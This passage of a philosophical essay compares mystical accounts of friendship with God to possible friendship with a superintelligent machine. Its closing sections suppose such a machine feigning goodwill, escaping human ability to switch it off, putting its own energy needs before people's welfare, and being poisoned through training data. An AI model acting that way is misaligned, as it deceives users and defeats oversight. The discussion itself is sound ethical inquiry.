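His poems are bolder. In *I am the One whom I love*, he and his beloved are "two souls incarnated in one body", which reverses the Greek saying that friends are one soul in two bodies. Two souls might still be friends. But in a line from the collection *Sayings*, he tells God, "Your existence is my own, and it is also my will", where only the word "your" still distinguishes the two.

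Louis Massignon, a French scholar who spent his career studying al-Hallaj, thought that al-Hallaj was describing a change in who was speaking. On this reading, God's uncreated spirit briefly transforms the human spirit so that God and the man act together, but God does not become a man and the two do not become a single being. Schimmel reports several other defences. The Persian poet Attar compared al-Hallaj to the burning bush from which God spoke to Moses. Rumi compared him to iron that grows red-hot in the fire and imagines that it is the fire. An Indian writer compared him to a gazelle so infatuated with a gardener that she cries out that she is a human being. The bush and the iron explain how al-Hallaj could speak as God without being God, but neither can love. Only the gazelle comparison includes love for someone else, since the gazelle loves the gardener and remains a separate being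 even though she believes she is human.

Sufis called the experience *fana*, "passing away", and paired it with *baqa*, "subsistence". The mystic passes away from his own existence and goes on existing in God. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Baqa wa fana* traces the terms to the Baghdad Sufi al-Kharraz and quotes an earlier Sufi's remark that such a person "is as he was, when he was before he was". If he meant this literally, there would be no friendship, because the mystic would no longer exist as a separate person.

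But the moment Sufis had in mind is in Qur'an 7:172, where God brings out all of Adam's descendants and asks whether he is not their Lord, and they say that he is. Sawai (2011), in *Fanā' and Baqā' in Junayd's Theory of the “Primordial Covenant”*, explains that al-Junayd and others saw this covenant as the ideal relationship between God and human beings. A covenant has two parties, so a Sufi who returns to that moment can still answer God, but if he returns to the moment before the question, nobody is there to answer.

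### Love without lovers

Most early Sufis treated God and the lover as distinct even at the highest stage. *From Ḥubb to ʿIshq* (Lumbard, 2007) quotes Rabi'a, an eighth-century woman who told God that she gave him two loves, one out of yearning and one because he deserved it. Shaqiq Balkhi, who died in 810, described four stages on the way to God: asceticism, fear, desire for paradise and love. In the last, the heart loves what God loves and hates what God hates. This is an agreement between two wills, much like the affinity that Ibn Taymiyya later defended.

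Disagreement grew over the word *ishq*, passionate love. The word does not occur in the Qur'an, and many theologians considered such love a sickness of the heart. Al-Daylami, a tenth-century Sufi, reports that his teacher rejected the word until he read a treatise by al-Junayd in its favour. Al-Daylami then put *ishq* at the top of a list of eleven degrees of love. *Khilla*, a form of the word for Abraham's intimate friendship with God, comes fifth. Ibn al-Qayyim later put intimate friendship at the top and passion lower. The order matters because passion, on al-Daylami's account, boils over until the lover has nothing left of his own, whereas a friend must keep something of his own to be a friend.

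Al-Hallaj had written that *ishq* belongs to God's essence and existed before the world. Ahmad al-Ghazali, the younger brother of the theologian who told the story of Barkh, based his account of the spiritual path on this idea in his Persian *Sawanih* (1114). He held that the lover and the beloved come from love, just as the Arabic words for them, *ashiq* and *ma'shuq*, come from the same root as *ishq*.

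On the path Ahmad al-Ghazali describes, the seeker first gives up everything except the beloved. A desire for even a single hair of creation would hold him back. When his love is pure, the beloved turns out to need him, because the beloved can enjoy his own beauty only as it is reflected in the lover's gaze. The lover then becomes more the beloved than the beloved himself, and the lover's neediness turns into the coyness of someone who knows he is loved. Finally both disappear into love. The "beloved" here is God as people believe in him, and al-Ghazali thought the seeker had to go beyond this God to the divine essence, which is love itself.

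In Ahmad al-Ghazali's account, the human lover has something to give God only for a moment, halfway along the path, when he reflects back, like a mirror, a beauty that was never his. At the end of the path he has no will, and the God he loved is gone too. From the perspective of love, al-Ghazali writes, "the lover and the beloved are both other, just like strangers."

Lumbard stresses that Ahmad al-Ghazali wrote as a spiritual guide and not as a theorist. But he did think that the lover and the beloved really come from something more basic than either, and on that view friendship with God is a stage that the seeker leaves behind. If he were describing only how union feels, friendship could survive it, since people deep in conversation with a friend also forget themselves without harm.

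### Colour in the cloth

A century before Ibn al-Qayyim connected *khalil* with a verb for passing into gaps, Ibn Arabi had used the same verb to describe more than a feeling that fills the heart. In the chapter on Abraham in *The Seals of Wisdom* (also known in English as *The Bezels of Wisdom*), he writes that Abraham is God's *khalil* because he permeated all the qualities of the divine essence, as a colour permeates a coloured thing. The colour is present throughout the thing and cannot exist without it.

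Ibn Arabi adds that one may say the reverse, that God permeates Abraham's existence. Whatever permeates a thing lies hidden in it and feeds it, as water soaks into wool and makes it swell. Creatures are hidden in God as his names, hearing and sight if we look at God, while God is hidden in the creature as its hearing, sight, hand and foot if we look at the creature. Ibn Arabi takes the second list from the hadith of extra devotions, which more cautious scholars interpreted as describing obedience.

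For Ibn Arabi, God and creatures therefore sustain each other: "You are His nourishment by conditions, and He is your nourishment by existence." God gives existence to everything, and each creature supplies the particular way in which existence shows itself, much as red glass makes a lamp's light red. Ibn Arabi connects this with Abraham's habit of feeding his guests, since food also spreads through every part of whoever eats it.

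Ibn Arabi is not claiming that God depends on Abraham to exist. He distinguishes God's essence from his being a god. An essence with no relation to anything would not be a god to anyone, just as a woman who knows chemistry is not a teacher until she has a pupil. He criticises Abu Hamid al-Ghazali for saying that people could know God while ignoring the world. At best, he argues, they could know that something eternal exists, but not that it is God. He also does not claim that Abraham is God. He says that he himself has two aspects, God's and his own, but that God does not get an "I" from him and he is only the place where God appears.

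Ibn Arabi describes a last stage of insight in which people see their own forms in God and still recognise one another as distinct. Souad Hakim, in *The Way of Walâya (Sainthood or Friendship of God)*, uses Ibn Arabi's image of a circle to make a similar point. Every point on the circumference has its own line to the centre, with no third party in between, and the centre remains one however many lines meet there. Many people nevertheless thought that Ibn Arabi had made God and the world one thing when he explained much of the *munasaba*, or affinity, that Abu Hamid al-Ghazali had left unexplained.

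Hakim says that Sufis thought the will was the essence of a human being, and that a friend of God moves from being for himself to being for God. Sufis gave up saying "mine". In his chapter on Abraham, Ibn Arabi holds that God's knowledge follows what each creature is and does not determine it. People who ask God why he did something to them will find that it came from themselves. This gives the human friend more independence than Crescas did, because in Ibn Arabi's view God did not invent the friend's character. But it also leaves the friend very little to argue with God about. When Abraham pleaded for Sodom, he thought that God might do one thing or another, whereas Ibn Arabi writes that God wills only "the matter as it is".

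Ibn Arabi gives God and his friend more to do for each other than the other mystics discussed here do. "He praises me, and I praise Him," he writes, and he asks how anyone can speak of independence when he helps and assists God. But cloth and colour also depend on each other, and they are not friends. God also appears in every creature. Abraham is called God's friend because he gathered all of God's qualities rather than some, so he differs from a stone or a sinner in how completely he shows God. Aristotle held that friends must wish each other well, and neither mutual dependence nor showing God completely establishes that God and Abraham do.

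### Cleaving

*Devekut*, or cleaving to God, comes from a Hebrew verb meaning to cling or stick. In Deuteronomy, Moses tells the Israelites to love God and cleave to him. In Genesis a man cleaves to his wife and they become one flesh, but in the Book of Ruth the same verb describes Ruth clinging to her mother-in-law, and they remain two separate people.

The rabbis of the Talmud wondered how anyone could cleave to a God whom scripture calls a consuming fire. They answered that marrying one's daughter to a scholar or doing business on a scholar's behalf counts as cleaving to God. Nahmanides asked for more in his comment on Deuteronomy 11:22, where he describes people who remember God and his love so constantly that they talk to others with their mouths while their hearts stay with God. Such people plainly still exist as distinct persons, since they go on talking to others.

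Gershom Scholem, who founded the modern academic study of Kabbalah, thought this sort of closeness was typical of Jewish mysticism. In *Major Trends in Jewish Mysticism* (1941), he argued that Jewish mystics very rarely describe complete union, and that even in ecstasy they almost always keep a sense of the distance between creator and creature. He preferred to translate *devekut* as "communion". If he was right, most Jewish mystics never faced the difficulty that Aristotle saw, but the inequality between God and the mystic remained.

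Moshe Idel challenged him in *Kabbalah: New Perspectives* (1988) with texts that are hard to read as communion. Abraham Abulafia, a thirteenth-century Spanish kabbalist, wrote of a man who clings so closely to God that he is God and God is he. Isaac of Acre, a generation later, compared the soul to a jug of water poured into a running spring. Shneur Zalman of Liady, who founded the Chabad branch of Hasidism in the eighteenth century, wrote that God swallows the person who truly cleaves to him, until nobody could count that person as a separate being.

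A defender of Scholem could reply that Abulafia and Isaac followed the philosophers, who held that the soul joins an intellect that comes from God, not the infinite God himself. This protects God's uniqueness, but the friend still loses his separate existence, whether he is absorbed into the intellect or into God. Idel's examples show that some Jews did mean union, but not how many, and Scholem had said only that it was rare.

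Dov Ber of Mezhirech, Shneur Zalman's teacher, drew his image from the two silver trumpets that God tells Moses to make in Numbers. By a pun on the Hebrew word, he read them as two "half-forms". For him, a human being without God is only half a form, and so is God without human beings. This is a daring claim, and he presumably expected his listeners not to take it too literally. But two halves that need each other are a better image of friendship than a jug of water in a spring, because neither half disappears when they meet.

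### Eckhart and the bread

Meister Eckhart, a Dominican who taught in Paris like Aquinas, says in one of his German sermons that love exists only where it finds equality or makes it, so a master and his servant cannot really love each other. He once considered whether he wanted to accept anything from God, and decided to think hard about it, because whoever accepts a gift is below the giver as a servant is below his master. He did not expect it to be like that in eternal life. Kierkegaard's king had the same worry about being a benefactor and meant to solve it by coming down to the maiden, whereas Eckhart wanted to be high enough not to need the favour.

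The archbishop of Cologne began proceedings against Eckhart in 1326. Eckhart appealed to the pope but died before the verdict. In March 1329 Pope John XXII condemned 28 propositions, 17 as heretical and 11 as evil-sounding, though he allowed that the 11 might have a Catholic sense if explained enough. The 17 included the remark about accepting gifts and the claim that God changes us into himself completely, with no distinction left, as bread in the sacrament becomes the body of Christ. They also included the claim that a good man should conform his will to God's so fully that, if God somehow willed him to have sinned, he should not wish he hadn't.

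Of Eckhart's examples, the bread of the Eucharist is the most damaging to friendship. According to Catholic teaching, nothing of the bread remains except its appearance, so if God changes a person in that way, God is left with only the appearance of a friend. Eckhart's defence was that he was speaking of the just man only in so far as he is just. Justice is the same in the man and in God, but the man also has a body, a history and a temper, and in these he is nothing like God. According to the pope's bull, Eckhart withdrew before his death anything in the propositions that might lead people into heresy. His defence makes his words less alarming but also less helpful, because the man remains unequal to God in everything except his justice.

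The standard Christian answer was already two centuries old. Bernard of Clairvaux held that the Father and the Son are one because they share one substance, whereas a soul is one spirit with God because their wills agree. In his treatise on loving God, he compares the soul to a drop of water that seems to vanish in a lot of wine, taking on its taste and colour, but he adds that the soul's substance will remain. Aquinas took the same view. On this account there are clearly two friends, because they agree, as Aristotle thought friends should, but their substances remain distinct.

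Bernard and Aquinas think the soul agrees with God because it loves the same good, whereas a flatterer agrees out of fear. So even if the human will never differs from God's, it still adds something, since nobody's love becomes less his own because someone else shares it. The weakness of this account is that a union of wills does not give the soul the equality with God that Eckhart wanted, because God's love is still infinitely greater than the soul's.

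### Loving God with God's own love

John of the Cross, a sixteenth-century Spanish friar and poet, wanted the soul to be God's equal while the two remained distinct friends. *The Spiritual Canticle* is his commentary on his own poem, in which the soul is a bride looking for Christ, her bridegroom. In his comment on stanza 28, he argues that our works and sufferings are nothing to God, who needs none of them. God wants only to exalt the soul, and the most he can exalt her is to make her equal to himself. He therefore values only her love, because love tends "to make the lover equal to the object loved". In this "equality of friendship" the two hold their possessions in common, and John cites Jesus's words to the disciples about friends and servants as evidence.

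The principle about love is not obviously true, since many people love someone without becoming that person's equal. John gives a better explanation in his comment on stanza 38, available in an older translation in Poet Seers' *Stanza xxxviii*. He says that nobody in love is content without feeling that he loves as much as he is loved. The soul finds that even its best love on earth falls short of God's, so it longs for heaven, where it will love God as strongly as God loves it.

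The soul can love God as much as God loves it because it will love "with the will and strength of God Himself". This strength is the Holy Spirit, who makes up for whatever the soul's own love lacks. John of the Cross cites Aquinas for the view that even in heaven the soul would not be satisfied with loving God any less than this. He was probably relying on a treatise on happiness wrongly attributed to Aquinas, whose own account makes charity finite.

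John's view also seems to invite Aquinas's objection to Peter Lombard, that God would then be doing all the loving. But John says that the soul's will "is not destroyed". God gives the soul his love and shows it how to love, as if he put an instrument into its hands, taught it to play and then played it together with the soul. Unlike the axe in Aquinas's argument, the soul does some of the loving, although most of the skill is God's.

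This gives the soul a real part in the loving, but the equality is odd. A debtor who repays a loan with money his creditor gave him really does repay it, and he can be glad of that, but he does not become as rich as the creditor. John seems to care about the gladness. He asks why the bride speaks of loving God before she speaks of seeing him, when the happiness of heaven consists in seeing God. His answer is that the mind receives when it sees, whereas the will gives when it loves, and someone in love thinks first of giving. Most theologians had tried to explain how a human being could benefit God, but John thinks that a friend above all needs to be able to give back as much as she gets, even if God supplied what she gives.

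In his comment on stanza 39, John of the Cross calls souls "truly gods by participation, equals and companions of God". But he keeps a distinction that the pope thought Eckhart had failed to keep. He says Jesus prayed for the saints to be one with God through a union of love, not "essentially and naturally", as the Son is with the Father. A little later John speaks of a "substantial union", so his wording is less consistent than his doctrine. Most of his images keep the soul and God distinct. The bridegroom and the bride sing together like a nightingale, and he gives her his voice so that she can sing to God with him. But John also compares the soul in this life to coal that the fire has transformed and is slowly turning to ash. He thinks the same flame will not hurt in heaven.

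### Two hours a day

Teresa of Avila, who worked with John to reform the Carmelite order, starts with something much more ordinary than union. In *Life of St. Teresa of Jesus*, she describes mental prayer, the silent kind, as simply "being on terms of friendship with God" and often talking in secret with someone who we know loves us. A newer translation, quoted by the Australian Catholic website Misacor, calls it "an intimate sharing between friends", which is close to what Aristotle thought friends chiefly do. Such sharing takes two people, and they cannot be perfectly alike, or they would have nothing to tell each other.

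Teresa agrees with Aristotle that a lasting friendship needs characters that match. She says God's character is perfect and ours is vicious, sensual and ungrateful, so at first we can't love him as he loves us. Aristotle would have concluded that the friendship cannot begin. Teresa tells her readers to put up with the discomfort of spending time with someone so different from themselves, because God puts up with them and waits for them to become like him. She suggests at least two hours a day, even if their thoughts wander. She thinks the likeness comes from spending time together, as it often does between longtime friends.

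Teresa of Ávila writes that she spent more than 18 of her 28 years of prayer trying to reconcile God with the world. For some years she often paid more attention to the hourglass, wishing the time over, than to anything devout. She says it took courage to keep praying, because she was like someone plotting treason against a king who knew about it, while never leaving his presence.

Teresa watches the hourglass while she prays, which a mystic who had passed away in God would not do. Her will here is still her own and often opposed to God's, and she says that God sometimes had to force her to pray. Yet she readily calls the relationship friendship. By Aristotle's standard it is at most the beginning of a friendship, because only God is behaving as a friend should.

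Teresa later described two stages of union with God in *The Interior Castle* (1577). In the earlier stage, God and the soul are like two candles whose flames join in a single light but which can be pulled apart again. In the later stage, which she calls spiritual marriage, they are like rain that has fallen into a river and can't be separated from it. But two chapters further on, she tells her nuns that the purpose of this marriage is good works, and that Martha, who did the housework, and her sister Mary, who sat listening to Jesus, must work together. The united soul still has work to do, so it must still be a distinct person.

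## Could any of these answers apply to a superintelligent machine?

Theologians worked out these answers for God, but some people now expect to build something else far above human beings. A superintelligent machine would be smarter and more capable than any human. *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?*, a 2025 commentary from the American research institute RAND, names OpenAI and Meta among the companies that want to make one.

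Some people already talk about AI in religious terms. Religion News Service's *Building God, Fearing Doom* (2026) describes "a theology of sorts" in Silicon Valley. RAND researchers analysed 43 cases in which conversations with AI had reinforced the delusions of users, some of whom believed they were in touch with the universe or a higher power. In *A Quick Thought on Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Philosophy of Religion* (2016), the philosophy blogger exapologist expected superintelligent machines to give philosophers actual gods to study. He asked what relationships with them would be appropriate and whether they would have obligations to us. *A Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem*, a 2024 conference paper, equates superintelligence with omniscience, which theologians have studied for centuries. But a machine could know more than any human and still be ignorant of a great deal.

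Few of these writers discuss friendship. Those who do mostly discuss chatbots and social robots, and none of them goes through the theologians' answers one by one. Applying those answers to a superintelligent machine therefore requires inference, except where a modern writer makes the comparison.

### An idol that talks

Catholic writers have worried more about worship. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on artificial intelligence that Pope Francis approved, warns that putting a human artefact in God's place is idolatry. It cites the story of the golden calf, among other passages. It suggests that AI may tempt people more than older idols did, because the idols in the Psalms have mouths but do not speak, whereas AI can speak or at least seem to. People might turn to it as an "Other" greater than themselves, with which to share existence and responsibilities. Because human beings design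 AI, train it on human material and keep it running, the note concludes that anyone who worshipped it would really be worshipping humanity.

Friends do not worship each other, so an argument against worshipping a machine is not directly an argument against friendship with one. But sharing existence and responsibilities with a machine comes close to the shared life that Aristotle expected of friends. The Vatican also quotes the Book of Wisdom, where a man is better than the idol he makes because he has life and the idol never has. This argument would apply to a superintelligent machine as much as to a simple one, since it depends on life and not on ability. It would be little help to someone who had to deal with such a machine, because being alive would not make him its equal in knowledge or power.

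In the University of Lucerne's *Belief in the Sacred Super AI* (2026), the theological ethicist Peter Kirchschlaeger objects that faith in superintelligence offers no personal relationship with the divine. Machines already talk with people, so he presumably means that there is nobody on the other side of the conversation. Philosophers have been debating whether that is true of robots.

### Danaher's robots

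The philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019) that robots could plausibly be our friends in the sense Aristotle valued most. He had already discussed equality in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Critics say that people could never feel on an equal footing with a robot, because it would be better than them at some things, such as recognising faces and calculating, and worse at others.

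Danaher answered that robots might one day meet all of Aristotle's conditions. He added that it would be enough if their behavior made people think they did, since we cannot see into our human friends' minds either and judge them by what they do. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, he thinks ordinary friendship requires only "certain consistent performances".

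Danaher was answering people who thought that robots could do too little to be friends. If the machine is already far more intelligent than its human friend, further progress widens the gap. His point about behaviour still holds, but only because he treats equality as a matter of what friends perceive. Aristotle thought that the distance itself ended a friendship, whatever the friends believed. A vastly superior machine that acted as an equal would be like Kierkegaard's king, who disguises himself as a beggar to court the maiden.

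The usual objection to Danaher, which the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship* repeats, is that a chatbot's caring behaviour comes from code, not care. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, accept this but argue that the friendship also fails from the human side. They think nobody can wish present AI systems well for their own sake, because such systems have no good of their own. Unlike human beings and animals, software has no needs or interests that are independent of anyone else's. A user may want a chatbot to keep running, but only in the way that Aristotle's man wants his wine to keep, so that he can have it himself.

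Aquinas's believer could not add to God's good but could be glad of it. No one could be glad of a machine's good in this way if the machine had none. Lott and Hasselberger limit their argument to existing systems. Whether it would cover a superintelligent machine depends on whether the machine had interests. Intelligence alone would not settle that, since a chess program can beat every human player without benefiting from winning.

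### Raising the human, lowering the machine

Aquinas's answer, that God raises the human friend, assumes that the greater friend has a life to share and can make the other able to share it. The nearest technological proposal is to enhance human minds. Enhancement means raising people's physical, mental or sensory abilities above the normal range, for instance with electronic devices in the body. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), published with Pope Leo XIV's permission, discusses transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, including ageing and death. The commission contrasts these hopes with deification, which it regards as a gift from God that makes people truly human. In *Orthodoxy, Magnifica Humanitas, and transhumanism*, the Orthodox scientist Gayle Woloschak finds the same idea of deification in Leo's encyclical.

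Enhancement would increase what people can do, whereas charity changes what they love. Someone with a faster mind might follow the machine's reasoning better and still not care about it. She also might not catch up. Al-Ghazali's student could reach his teacher's level because the teacher stayed where he was, but engineers would probably keep improving the machine. *Theophanies of the Future* (Cannon, 2025) even imagines a superintelligence meeting something that is a superintelligence compared to itself. In that case, anyone who reached one level would find another above it.

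People could also change too much. Aristotle raised this difficulty about the friend who becomes a god, and a commentator in the National Catholic Reporter makes a similar point about posthumanists, who in his account want to free consciousness from the body. He thinks they are promising to annihilate human persons, not enhance them. Aquinas could say that grace leaves its recipient human, but nobody knows in advance how much of a person engineers could replace with implants before that person was no longer human.

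If God comes down instead, as in Kierkegaard's story, the greater friend has to accept real limits. A machine could speak simply and warmly, and this need not be dishonest. In the rabbis' account of Sinai, God adapted his voice to his listeners, but they knew who was speaking. People who use companion chatbots may be less clear about who or what is speaking to them. Baggot, a theologian who writes about these chatbots, thinks the danger of deception is greatest for adolescents, the isolated, the bereaved and the elderly.

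A real descent is harder to describe. Engineers might run a smaller version of the machine that reasoned no better than a human being, but then the person would be friends with the smaller version, as if the king had sent a deputy. The machine might instead keep its full abilities and leave most of them unused, which is how Loke understands Christ's life on earth. Like the landowner, it could then leave whenever it liked. If its makers imposed the limits, this would not be a descent in Kierkegaard's sense, because his god chooses to become a servant out of love.

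### Promises, benefits and mergers

Unequal parties can make a covenant. The International Theological Commission describes the biblical covenant as an "asymmetrical reciprocity", in which God's freedom comes first and human freedom responds to it. But a covenant does require a party that keeps its word, or one that the other side can hold to its word.

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, would not let a machine be such a party. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he argues that AI systems must remain legal objects because rights belong only to those capable of duties and moral reflection. He places responsibility on the developers, companies and governments behind them. People could then make agreements with a machine's owners, but not with the machine. He also insists that AI must stay a tool and never become a master. Aristotle thought nobody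 can be friends with a tool, so Benanti's rule would exclude friendship however intelligent the machine became. One reader commented on the article that his position condemns superintelligent agents to slavery before anyone has found out what they are.

If a machine could make promises, which Benanti denies, people could enforce them as long as they could switch it off. They would be the more powerful friend, though the less intelligent one. If they lost that power, they would depend on the machine's willingness to keep its word, as Moses depended on God's. They would have its record of keeping promises, but it would have built up most of that record while they could still punish it for breaking them.

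Some kalam theologians held that love consists in giving benefits. By that definition, a machine that reliably helped people would love them. Some modern writers focus instead on the human's affection. Lott and Hasselberger quote the bioethicist Nancy Jecker, who says people can have "e-friendships" with robots, based on one-way affection. They also quote the roboticist Kate Darling, who compares robots to pets and notes that people can care for something that does not care back. With a superintelligent machine, the human would be in the pet's position, with less understanding and power.

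Both versions give up mutuality. Hornsby (2025), in *Can humans be friends with social robots?*, keeps mutual love and mutual recognition as conditions of friendship and concludes that people have at most "quasi-friendships" with existing robots, which look like friendships but are not. Ibn Taymiyya's solution would be to say that the machine loves in a manner fitting to it, but he relied on scripture for the assurance that God loves people, and nobody has such an assurance about a machine.

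Union with God threatened to remove one of the two friends, and the same would happen if a person merged with a machine so completely that only one mind remained. A writer in the National Catholic Reporter defends a milder hope, taken from the Jesuit scientist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who distinguished using technology to escape the individual body from using it to deepen humanity's collective consciousness. In the second case, people would draw closer to each other through machines, and a machine would not have to be anyone's friend.

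A person might also keep a separate mind but come to want whatever the machine wanted. For this to be the agreement of wills that Bernard and Aquinas described, the person would have to love the same good as the machine. Someone who always took a cleverer machine's advice might agree with it only because he had stopped judging for himself.

### What the theologians could take for granted

The theologians assumed that God is good, and Abraham's argument over Sodom depended on that assumption, but a machine's goodwill would have to be shown. Danaher remarks that people who need care are seldom on an equal footing with their carers, because they can flourish only through the carers' goodwill. Human beings might depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way.

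A superintelligent machine's behaviour would be weaker evidence of friendship than a human's. People usually can't pretend to like each other perfectly or for long, but a much more intelligent machine might. Its apparent goodwill might also serve somebody else. RAND's researchers warn that attackers could tamper with an AI's training data to exploit people who take it for a higher power. Benanti wants no superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can build it safely and control it, and the public has consented, whereas nobody could ask for such assurances before befriending the God who made them.

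The debt of gratitude that people owe to God for making them also has no obvious counterpart with a machine, because people make machines. If anything, the machine would owe its existence to us, and Aristotle's remark that craftsmen love their work more than it would love them suggests that the machine might love us less than we love it.

Developers could try to train a machine to be friendly, but friendliness put there by someone else is open to the love potion objection. By Aquinas's standard, the friendliness would be the machine's own only if the machine could withdraw it, and people who feared a superintelligent machine would want to make sure that it could not.

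Finally, a God who lacks nothing has no ulterior motive for loving anyone. Benanti notes that AI needs vast amounts of energy, water and rare minerals. People need energy and water too, so a machine might have reasons to put its own supply before their welfare, a worry theologians did not have about God. The same need might make friendship easier in one respect, because people could give the machine something it lacked. But if Lott and Hasselberger are right about software, supplying it with electricity would not be a gift, just as putting petrol in a car is not.
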